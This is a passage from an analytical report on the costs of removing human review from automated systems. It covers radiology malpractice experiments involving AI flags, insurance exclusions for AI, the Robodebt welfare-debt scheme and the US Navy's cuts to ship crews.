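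Telling people about false alarms removed the whole penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case it reduced the penalty by less than six points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people reading each version. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic once they hear that it makes mistakes, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. If so, a radiologist's lawyer will want the jury to hear the AI's error rates, but a hospital that has never measured them won't be able to provide them.

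### One look or two

The same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026, again using a missed brain bleed. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor orders a CT scan before giving a drug that would make any bleeding worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient gets the drug and suffers permanent brain damage.

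In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after the flag. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. The article's second paragraph states this result backwards.

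The difference is about 22 percentage points, though given the sample sizes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33. The two results are close to those of the first experiment, where 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed and 56.3% did when there was no AI. An unaided first reading therefore seems to cancel most or all of the penalty for contradicting the AI. The researchers didn't test why, but perhaps two readings seem more careful than one, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong answer both times.

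Breast screening uses a different kind of "double reading", in which a second radiologist reads the scan. The experiment also covers only scans that the AI had flagged, whereas in Sweden's MASAI trial the scans that lost their second reader were those the software rated less risky. If a cancer turns up in one of those, the nearest match in the experiments is the version where the AI missed it too, in which participants were no harsher than without AI. A hospital that drops second readings only for scans the software rates as low risk may therefore add less liability than the 22 points suggest. It would still have to explain to a jury why it had departed from guidelines that recommend two readers. Neither experiment tested that situation, or one where no person had read the scan.

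### From a written case to a courtroom

The mock jurors in these experiments each read a short text and gave an opinion without discussing it. Real jurors listen to lawyers and expert witnesses for days and then have to agree with each other. They also have to decide whether the radiologist's failure caused the injury, whereas the mock jurors judged only the duty of care.

Mock jurors also sided with the patient much more often than real juries do. More than half did so even when the case involved no AI. TMLT's *Most common medical liability claims and costs*, which covers US claims closed between 2016 and 2018, reports that juries found for the defendant in 87% of radiology trials. Part of the gap must exist because defendants tend to settle the cases they expect to lose. Even so, 75% is not a good estimate of a radiologist's chance of losing in court. The difference between the two versions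 is more informative than either percentage, but even that difference may shrink once an expert witness explains how easy the bleed was to miss.

Few claims reach a jury. Of the 1,403 radiology claims in the TMLT figures, 63% ended without payment because the patient dropped them or a court dismissed them. Another 31% led to a payment, and 4%, or about 56, were resolved at trial. Patients won around seven of those trials.

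Jurors' attitudes can still affect the other claims. A lawyer who expects a jury to blame the radiologist will ask for a larger settlement and is less likely to drop the case. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 experiment, said its findings could help hospitals decide whether to settle, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nobody has measured how much jurors' views of AI affect settlements.

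### Eighty-eight cents a scan

The 22 points can be turned into a rough cost per scan:

*added liability cost = claims per scan × rise in the chance of losing × payment*

Suppose, for illustration, that one scan in 100,000 leads to a claim and that losing the case costs $400,000. A 22-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing then adds $88,000 per 100,000 scans, or 88 cents per scan.

Actual payments suggest that the two assumptions are reasonable. Payments averaged $452,240 in the TMLT figures, while a 2026 analysis of the national database of malpractice payments found an average of $344,197 for radiology since 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*.

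The claim rate is less certain. In an American Medical Association survey, 3.9% of radiologists had been sued in the previous year (Hardiman, 2026, *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians*). Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* gives an average of 49.4 examinations a day and 39.1 working days a quarter, or about 7,700 examinations a year. These figures imply roughly one claim per 200,000 examinations, half the rate in the example. But the survey included only 243 radiologists, so the 3.9% represents about ten people.

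Jeffrey Robinson and colleagues studied 149 scans that had led to malpractice claims and estimated that emergency scans were four or five times as likely as others to lead to a claim (*Radiology Malpractice Claims Much More Likely to Involve ED Than Other Sites*, 2020). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Added liability cost per scan |
|---|---|
| One claim per 100,000 scans, $400,000 payment | $0.88 |
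| One claim per 200,000 scans | $0.44 |
| One claim per 40,000 scans, a high figure for emergencies | $2.20 |
| $785,000 payment, the average for major permanent injuries | $1.73 |
| Only the 4% of claims that go to trial are affected | $0.04 |
| A single reading also doubles the number of claims | $3.88 |

The last row matters because the experiments did not measure how many patients sue. A flag that the radiologist overruled stays in the records, where a patient's lawyer can find it, and may make a case promising that nobody would otherwise have taken. Extra claims also cost money, because even claims that patients dropped or courts dismissed cost an average of $28,110 to defend.

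For comparison, Medicare pays a radiologist $39.41 in 2026 for reading a CT scan of the head, according to the *CY2026 MPFS Final Rule Impact Tables 7xxxx series*. A second look by the same person should cost much less, because the patient's history is already familiar and the report is mostly written. But a radiologist who reads 49.4 examinations in an eight-hour day spends just under ten minutes on each, and at that rate 88 cents pays for about 13 seconds.

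So liability alone probably doesn't justify reading every scan twice, but it might justify changing the order of work. A radiologist could still read each scan without the AI, then see the AI's result and take a second look only at the flagged scans. If the AI flags one scan in ten and a second look costs $4, the average cost is 40 cents a scan, less than the 88 cents in the example and about the same as the 44 cents in the row below it. But the hospital would give up any time it saves by showing radiologists the AI's marks from the start. Bernstein told AJMC that each practice has to weigh reading time against liability (*AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability*, 2026).

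A low liability cost does not mean that a second reading is worth little to patients. Most people harmed by a medical error never sue, so the hospital's legal bill reflects only a small part of the harm. The value of the errors caught has its own place in the net-saving formula, and for a missed brain bleed it could be far larger than 88 cents a scan. (Compensation shouldn't count twice, however. If the cost of an uncaught error already includes what the hospital will pay the patient, only legal fees and insurance belong under liability.)

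Fear of lawsuits can also change how radiologists read scans. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because the disagreement "will be used against you" if they turn out to be wrong. When the AI flags a scan, the safe choice for the radiologist is to call it abnormal and order another test. If half of the AI's flags are false alarms, as in the first experiment, many of those tests will be unnecessary. Patients and whoever pays for their care bear the cost. In the stroke case, wrongly reporting a bleed could keep a patient from getting a drug that would have helped.

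### Cover that depends on a human decision

Going from two readings to one changes the odds of losing a claim, but going from one to none can remove a doctor's protection altogether. The Medical Protection Society is a British-based organisation that defends doctors and pays claims against them. Its *New position* (December 2025) offers members help with matters arising from AI as long as "a human remains as the decision maker". It excludes fully autonomous AI, which it defines as a system where a clinician does not keep oversight or have the final say.

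Under that rule, a radiologist working as the only reader in a MASAI-style programme would still be protected, but one whose clinic lets software clear low-risk mammograms by itself, as in the Spanish design described earlier, might not be. The clinic might argue that auditing a sample of cleared scans counts as oversight, but the clinician would not have made the final decision on the rest. Medical Protection also excludes product liability, including claims arising from a system's failures or technical limitations. If an autonomous system missed a cancer because of a defect, a member could therefore be unprotected for both reasons.

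UK law requires doctors to have adequate insurance or indemnity for their work. A private doctor would therefore need to find cover elsewhere before using an excluded system. National Health Service hospitals have a state scheme for clinical negligence, so the exclusion matters less there.

General liability insurance is moving in the same direction, but its exclusions differ in scope. Most businesses buy it to cover injuries to outsiders, damage to their property and some other harms such as defamation. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The definition quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any trained system able to "create content or responses". A chatbot plainly fits that definition, but lawyers will probably argue about whether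 a program that only gives a mammogram a score does. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute".

These general exclusions mostly don't affect malpractice claims, because doctors have separate cover for those. They matter more to a firm like the one with the invoices, or to a shop whose chatbot gives dangerous advice. They apply if AI was involved, even if someone checked its output, so a firm that loses its cover under wording this broad can't get it back by rehiring its checkers. Unlike Medical Protection's rule, a blanket AI exclusion gives an organisation no reason to keep a human making the decision.

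It isn't clear how many policies now contain such exclusions. In July, more insurers were filing them with regulators, but their use would become visible only as policies came up for renewal (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In September, most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders to dispute what an old policy meant (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November, the exclusions were spreading through policies covering general liability and professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

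John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that blanket AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has a financial interest in its being available. Some British insurers have started to state explicitly that their policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

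### No published surcharge

The $15,000 rise in the firm's premium in the opening invoice example was invented. As of December 2026, no published insurance filing or survey of premiums documents a malpractice surcharge for removing a human reading. Any percentage for such a surcharge in a business plan is a guess unless an insurer's quotation supports it.

Malpractice premiums have been rising. Of the premiums that the American Medical Association tracks, 49.8% went up in 2024 and 39.9% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year*. But the run of increases began before most hospitals used AI to read scans. It also continued while the share of doctors sued in a year fell from 2.3% in 2016 to 1.8% in 2024, although that fall could be due to chance. Premiums also depend on factors such as the size of payments and what insurers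 earn on their investments, so a hospital whose premium rises after it buys AI can't conclude that the AI caused the increase.

Insurers would also have trouble setting the right surcharge. According to the American Medical Association, Medicare couldn't match paid malpractice claims to particular procedures, so it estimated each procedure's malpractice cost from premiums for whole specialties. Matching claims to how many times someone looked at a scan would be even harder.

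The illustrative figures suggest roughly what a fair surcharge might be. For a radiologist who reads 7,700 scans a year, an insurer would need to charge about $6,800 more a year to break even at 88 cents a scan, or about $3,400 at 44 cents. A quotation far above those amounts would suggest the insurer expects many more claims or doesn't want the business.

### Why no cover is worse than expensive cover

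A higher premium is a known cost that an organisation can subtract from the gross saving. Without cover, the organisation bears the risk itself, and the average loss no longer describes its position very well.

Suppose a clinic lets software read 20,000 scans a year without a radiologist and saves $10 on each, or $200,000 a year. Suppose also that one scan in 100,000 leads to a claim, and that the clinic loses 75% of claims and pays $400,000 for each loss. (The 75% is a placeholder, because no experiment has tested software working alone.) The clinic's expected loss is then $60,000 a year. If an insurer charges $90,000 a year to take on that risk, the clinic is still $110,000 a year better off.

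If nobody will insure the clinic, its average net saving is even higher, at $140,000. In most years it pays no claims and keeps the whole $200,000. But in about one year in seven it has to pay at least one claim, and some claims are much larger than average. The largest radiology payment in the TMLT figures was $3.7 million, which would take more than 18 years of savings to cover. A small clinic might close instead, leaving the patient without most of the compensation, so this is also a shifted cost.

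Large organisations can carry such risks more easily. A $3.7 million claim would barely affect Alphabet's finances. Governments usually pay their own claims, although the Australian government had to fund large settlements over welfare debts it had raised automatically. Insurance exclusions therefore give large organisations an advantage in removing human checks, regardless of how good their systems are.

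Insurers may also prefer to exclude AI from coverage rather than charge more for it, because one software fault can lead to many claims at once. Insurance works well when losses happen separately, so that premiums from the many clients without a claim pay for the few who have one. If 200 clinics use the same software and an update makes it miss a certain kind of tumour, they may all face claims together.

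### When the vendor accepts liability

A clinic can also ask the software's maker to accept the risk. Digital Diagnostics, an American company formerly called IDx, accepts it for a system that screens for diabetic eye disease. In 2018 the system became the first AI that US regulators authorised to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's retinas, and the software decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist.

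The company accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance for them. Its founder, the eye specialist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that this is the only fair arrangement, since the family doctor usually isn't qualified to check the result. Requiring a human check in that setting would do little to catch errors, though it would give people someone to blame for them.

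Vendor liability covers some of what Medical Protection excludes. It also puts the cost of errors on the company best able to reduce them, because a vendor can see errors from every clinic and correct the software for all of them. But the vendor will raise its price to recover that cost. A clinic comparing two systems should treat a higher fee that includes liability as partly an insurance premium.

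The promise covers only what the software concludes when a clinic uses it as intended. The clinic remains responsible if it photographs patients for whom the system isn't approved, or never tells a patient to see the specialist. If one fault produces hundreds of claims, a young company may not have enough insurance or cash to keep its promise.

It is unclear whether vendors will offer the same terms for radiology in general, where a system may look for many conditions and a radiologist usually has the final say. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

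### Fewer claims without a driver

Robotaxis provide the best evidence that removing a person can reduce liability. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo's cars over their first 25.3 million driverless miles, up to July 2024, with claims against human drivers in the same areas. The data for human drivers included more than 500,000 claims from over 200 billion miles.

Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the about 78 expected from human drivers over the same distance. It had two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the expected 26. Two is a small number and may be low by chance, but if the usual figure were seven, injury claims would still be down by nearly three-quarters. Human drivers in newer cars with modern safety features did only slightly better than the average human driver, so the result isn't just due to comparing new cars with old ones.

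Waymo staff co-wrote the paper, which is a reason for some caution. Still, claims are harder for a company to skew than most safety figures, because the people who file them are usually outsiders seeking money from it. The data also predate the freeway incidents that led California to act against Waymo in November 2026.

The comparison counts claims but not their cost, and one bad crash can cost more than many small ones. In 2024 Fortune reported that Cruise had agreed to pay between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its car had dragged. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the 24 injury claims that Waymo avoided would total $720,000, less than a tenth of that settlement. A company with a wealthy parent is a more attractive target for a lawsuit than a taxi driver with a basic policy. Insurance claims also reflect little of the harm from the San Francisco blackout, since a Waymo that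 delays an ambulance without hitting anything may never produce a claim.

Insurers have begun to price automated driving. In the clearest published example, Lemonade announced in January 2026 that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate per mile while the car's Full Self-Driving software was in control. Owners still have to supervise the car, so the discount reflects Lemonade's view of the software and driver together. It doesn't show what the company would charge for unsupervised driving.

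A taxi driver also differs from a second radiologist in that the driver does the job and makes most of the mistakes that lead to claims, so replacing the driver with software removes those mistakes. A second radiologist checks somebody else's work, and removing that check leaves the first reader's mistakes in place unless the software catches them. The software apparently caught them in MASAI, since interval cancers did not rise. If that continues in ordinary use, patients will have no more missed cancers to sue over than before, and the 22 points will not apply to a larger number of claims.

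## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a largely automated system, known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The system used a fixed calculation rather than machine learning. It spread a person's income evenly over the fortnights of a year or other period and compared these averages with the income the person had reported. The case is still relevant to removing human oversight because government staff used to investigate before raising a debt, and the expected savings depended on cutting most of that work.

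Robodebt is also one of the few cases in which an official inquiry compared forecast savings with final costs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the scheme was meant to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The government has since agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more.

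### What compliance officers used to do

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, so recipients had to report their earnings every two weeks. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. A mismatch was a reason to check for an overpayment, but didn't prove there was one.

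Before 2015, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing the largest and those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer looked through the file and asked the recipient about the mismatch. If that didn't settle it, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay records. The department raised debts only after these checks. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the inquiry's report, describes this process and what replaced it.

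Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the investigation. The department wrote to recipients, telling them to confirm or correct the employer's figure online. If someone didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the system averaged the figure over the period and raised a debt, often with a 10% penalty. It did the same to people who correctly confirmed the figure as their income for the year. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

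From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases its officers had once reviewed in a year. It expected to make around 783,000 assessments in the 2016–17 financial year, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). That is about 39 times the old annual number. The forecast savings therefore came mainly from debts that the department hoped to collect by pursuing far more people than its officers could have investigated, whereas Waymo's savings come mainly from wages.

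### How averaging created false debts

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of a year, for a total of A$26,000. The job then ends, and the person earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly claims benefits. If the employer's record gives the whole year as the period of employment, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The person then seems to have failed to report A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

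The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With an income of A$1,000, the person would have been entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. A person who owes nothing is therefore given a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

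Averaging would have worked for someone with a steady job all year, but many people on benefits have casual or short-term work. It would have worked in the example too if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to state the financial year. The software could also count the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name.

The department knew early on that it would have to average most people's income. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. At that rate, 60% of the full scheme's reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for an even larger share, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system.

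### What the government gained and lost

The government expected its 2015 package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The proposal to Cabinet forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about A$1,270 per review. The Royal Commission considered this unrealistic because a mismatch often had an innocent explanation, and because officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, which probably contained most of the money. Later budgets extended the scheme to more years without accounting for either problem.

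The inquiry's final estimate covers the cost of setting up, running, suspending and winding back the scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out the figures when the report appeared, and they are in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The table adds the second class-action settlement, which the government agreed to in 2025. The Attorney-General's Department announced the limits on the settlement's legal and administrative costs.

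| | A$ million | Kind of cost or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Costs counted by the inquiry | 971 | Mostly resources used up |
| Estimated savings | −406 | Mostly a transfer from recipients |
| **Net cost in 2023** | **565** | |
| Compensation, second settlement | 475 | Transfer to recipients |
| Legal costs, second settlement | up to 13.5 | Resources used up |
| Administration, second settlement | up to 60 | Resources used up |
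| **Net cost with second settlement** | **up to 1,114** | |

The table leaves out the first settlement, of A$112 million, because the A$971 million may already include it. The Royal Commission's summary of its report lists the cost of settling the class action among the costs it examined, but Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists the A$112 million separately. If the settlement is a separate cost, the net cost is about A$1.2 billion.

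The table also leaves out the debts themselves. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the first settlement, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled all the debts and promised to refund what it had collected. The refunds returned people's own money, and the government had never received the other A$1 billion or so. Cancelling the debts probably did cost something, since some of these people had been overpaid and no longer had to repay the excess.

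Some reports treat the cancelled debts as a loss. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is almost exactly the A$1.763 billion in debts plus the two settlements. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* adds up the same items. This total includes money the government was mostly never owed and omits the cost of running the scheme.

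For the country as a whole, compensation is also a transfer, because taxpayers lose what the victims gain. Australia did lose the time of officials, lawyers, consultants and investigators, worth roughly A$0.9 billion to A$1 billion on these figures. The A$406 million in savings doesn't offset that loss, since it was mostly money moved from recipients to the government. A government can have good reasons to recover real overpayments, such as fairness to people who report their income correctly, but this was a very expensive way to do it.

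The largest costs also came late. Cabinet approved the scheme in March 2015, and a court approved the second settlement in June 2026. In the meantime, there was no outside insurer to question the method.

### What recipients had to do

Robodebt shifted the work of establishing the facts from the department to the recipients. They had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some recipients didn't want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. Others had moved, never saw the letter, and first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so even people who had kept records could not easily find the mistake.

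This shift also made the work harder, because an officer could legally require an employer to hand over pay records, while a former employee could only ask for them. In the test case that later ended the scheme, the department used this power only after the recipient had sued, according to court submissions published by Victoria Legal Aid. If each of the 433,000 people spent ten hours on letters, phone calls and old bank statements, they lost about 4.3 million hours in total. At an illustrative A$25 an hour, that time was worth A$108 million, which the government did not include in its costs.

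People who didn't dispute the debt, or failed to disprove it, had to pay. The department deducted money from current benefits and took former recipients' tax refunds. It could also stop debtors from leaving the country.

The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme. It also knew of a third death that appeared to result from a letter sent in 2017. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, found the scheme responsible for harm to the families of people who took their own lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them". The departments may have reviewed individual cases, but they did not respond to the deaths by examining the scheme as a whole. The inquiry did not try to put a price on these or other wider harms.

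The first settlement compensated people for little more than the time they had been without their money. Simple interest of 5% on A$751 million for three years would be about A$113 million, close to the A$112 million the government paid. Money magazine reported that more than half of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50. Murphy thought the settlement favourable because he considered the claims for distress and negligence weak.

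The recipients' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence. The second settlement gives A$475 million to about 125,000 people who registered, or A$3,800 each on average. More than three times as many people had averaged debts. In September 2026 the government was planning a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

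### An unlawful method and ignored warnings

Averaging was unlawful regardless of how many people worked on it, because the Social Security Act bases these benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet the next month said no new legislation was needed, didn't mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

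In November 2019, the government conceded in the test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. Murphy later ruled that other debts in the class action were also invalid if the government had relied on averaged tax data without other evidence that the person had probably earned a steady income.

Before Robodebt, officers had used averaging in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that the result matched what they had earned. When the department removed the officers, it made this occasional estimate the normal way to calculate a debt. Even staff who still worked on the cases had little freedom to correct them. In January 2017, a whistleblower reported that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. The department could therefore demand money from people whose files contained proof that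 they didn't owe it.

By then, newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister explaining why averaging was inaccurate. A tribunal that reviews government decisions rejected averaging in about 29 cases up to May 2017. The department kept using the method and did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question. As with appeals on Meta's platforms, a person who challenged a decision could get one error corrected, but the system went on making others.

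The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed it. But officials had deceived the Ombudsman's office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It called both serious corrupt conduct. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. In 2021 Murphy had seen little evidence that ministers or officials knew the system was unlawful, and suspected a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy, but the later inquiries had many more documents and witnesses.

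The figures give a rough idea of how much damage this delay caused. By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. The final number was about 433,000, so up to 334,000 people, or about three-quarters, might have been spared if the government had abandoned averaging then. (The true number is somewhat lower, because the 99,404 don't include people caught by an earlier manual version.)

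### What the old checks would have caught

The old checks caught an unknown share of errors, but probably a high share of errors like the one in the example. The employer's pay records would have shown A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing after that, so an officer who obtained them would have seen that there was no debt. Officers would have had more trouble with old cases where the employer had closed or lost the records.

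The class action gives some evidence that the calculation worked when the department had better information. About 202,000 of its 648,000 members had debts that did not depend on averaging. The department had mostly assessed these debts from payslips, bank statements and other material that people provided. Murphy considered this information accurate and thought a challenge to the debts would probably fail. Some of the scheme's A$406 million in savings presumably came from such cases. The tax data was useful for finding possible overpayments, but it caused problems when the department treated it as proof.

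But human review alone would not have prevented the loss. In 2015 department staff ran a manual version of the scheme. They also relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond, so their involvement did not correct the averaging. After the criticism in early 2017, the department introduced a manual check for some of the system's known problems, but averaging continued for almost three more years. An automated system that waited for fortnightly pay records before raising a debt would have wronged far fewer people than officers who had to follow the averaging rule.

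The government could have afforded the old kind of check even on a large scale. If a proper review took three hours of an officer's time at A$60 an hour, reviewing all 866,857 cases in the original plan would have cost A$156 million. At ten hours each, the reviews would have cost A$520 million, still well below the roughly A$1.1 billion the government lost. The obstacle was staffing, because the reviews would have taken 43 years at 20,000 cases a year.

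The department probably should not have reviewed so many cases. When each review costs A$180, opening a file makes financial sense only if the department expects to recover more than that, which is consistent with its old practice of picking the 20,000 most promising files a year. Automation made each extra review seem almost free to the department, so it had little reason to leave the weaker cases alone.

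## US Navy ships with smaller crews

In 2001 the US Navy began reducing the crews of its warships to save money. By 2009 its cruisers and destroyers carried about 16% fewer enlisted sailors. As with Robodebt, the costs took years to appear. Maintenance bills rose by more than the Navy saved on pay. The smaller crews probably caused some of that rise, but nobody has established how much. In 2010 the Navy began putting sailors back.

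The Navy cut its crews using ordinary automation, new procedures and longer hours, not AI. Most of the sailors it removed did physical work or stood watch rather than reviewing a machine's output, so the case can't be used to estimate how many errors an AI system makes or how many a checker would catch. It is useful because the Navy removed people faster than it removed their work, and auditors then followed the costs for well over a decade. Few organisations have used AI in place of staff for nearly that long.

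### How the Navy arrived at smaller crews

The Navy tested its "optimal manning" plan on the destroyer USS Milius from June 2001 to October 2002. Crew members suggested ways to reduce their work, mostly cheap changes to rules and routines. *Impact of Manning and Infrastructure Initiatives on the Surface Navy* (Rodney, Bowes and colleagues, 2009) reports that the ship performed satisfactorily with 235 enlisted sailors, when similar destroyers had about 300. The Navy then applied the approach to other ships. It combined several watch positions into one and, in typical conditions at sea, stopped posting lookouts on the sides of the ship.

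Other cuts had little to do with the trials. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes them in *Military Readiness* (2010). The Navy calculates how many sailors a ship needs by adding up the hours of work at sea and dividing by a standard workweek. In February 2002 it raised that week from 67 to 70 hours. It also cut the allowance for getting out and putting away tools from 30% to 15%, and a general allowance for lost productivity from 20% to between 2% and 8%.

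Suppose, for illustration, that a ship has 1,000 hours of repairs a week and that both allowances apply to all of them:

*old standards: 1,000 × 1.30 × 1.20 ÷ 67 = 23.3 sailors*

*new standards: 1,000 × 1.15 × 1.05 ÷ 70 = 17.3 sailors*

The ship's calculated need for sailors is a quarter lower, but its repair work is unchanged. GAO found no proper analysis behind these changes. Navy officials said they had wanted to lower the calculated need to the number of positions already authorised, because ships had long sailed with fewer sailors than the formula required. They also cited a workweek study, but it covered a single ship and included a warning against applying its results to others. Between 2001 and 2009, the average destroyer's calculated need fell from 324 enlisted sailors to 259, and the number aboard fell from 290 to 240.

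Some of the expected staffing cuts were smaller than they first looked. The Navy planned to move pay and personnel clerks ashore and expected to save $427 million by 2011. The plan removed 2,313 positions but created 1,517 civilian ones on land, about two-thirds as many. In 2003, GAO reported that the Navy expected to save about $18 billion by using a 70% smaller crew on a planned new destroyer, but the Navy eventually built only three of those ships.

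### Lower pay bills and higher maintenance bills

The main evidence on costs comes from GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017), which found that the maintenance backlog and the total cost of operating and supporting ships both rose during the optimal manning period. Pendleton (2017), in *Navy Readiness*, gave Congress the changes for each type of ship. The table shows the average change in yearly cost per ship between the start of optimal manning and 2015, in millions of 2015 dollars.

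| Type of ship | Personnel | Maintenance | Combined | Share of the maintenance rise that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | +12.0 | 6% |
| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | +8.7 | 6% |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | +3.9 | 73% |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | +9.6 | No saving |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | +26.4 | 36% |

The last column shows the break-even point. For example, if smaller crews caused more than 6% of the rise in a destroyer's maintenance costs, they cost the Navy more than they saved.

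That threshold is too low for the original cuts, because by 2015 the Navy had put some of the sailors back. The average destroyer had 50 fewer sailors in 2009, which saved $5 million a year at an illustrative $100,000 per sailor. At that rate, the cuts lost money only if they caused more than about 54% of the rise in maintenance costs. GAO did not separate the effect of crew size from other causes, so it is uncertain whether the cuts saved money on destroyers.

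The Navy itself concluded that it had cut crews too far. In 2010 a review panel led by a retired admiral, Phillip Balisle, found that the surface fleet's readiness was well below acceptable levels. Admiral John Harvey, who had helped set up the panel, told Congress that the Navy had let the search for each year's savings "overtake our culture of operational effectiveness", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Fleet Readiness* (2010). The panel wanted 4,496 more positions at sea and 2,028 more ashore, according to a press report reproduced on the blog of retired officer CDR Salamander (2010). At the same illustrative price per position, these would cost about $650 million a year.

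The Navy has been slow to put sailors back. After recalculating the workload, it decided that a destroyer needed 32 more people and an amphibious transport dock 23 more. In 2023 it said that its surface ships had an average of 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017, according to Military Times' *Watchdog* (2023). Yet GAO had found in 2021 that the gap between required and actual crews had grown from 8% to 15%. This gap can widen even as ships gain sailors if the required crew size rises faster. For years the Navy had also made shortfalls look smaller by measuring them against funded positions, Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021) reported.

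### Longer weeks and later repairs

Most of the work on a ship stays the same when its crew shrinks. A destroyer has the same pumps to repair and the same hull to paint with 240 sailors as with 290, so the Navy's smaller crews worked longer and left some work undone.

A 2014 Navy study compared sailors' hours with the official week. The first two rows come from Pendleton, and the third is the remainder of the week's 168 hours.

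| Hours per week | Official | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Productive work | 70 | 90 |
| All time on duty | 81 | 108 |
| Left for sleep, meals and everything else | 87 | 60 |

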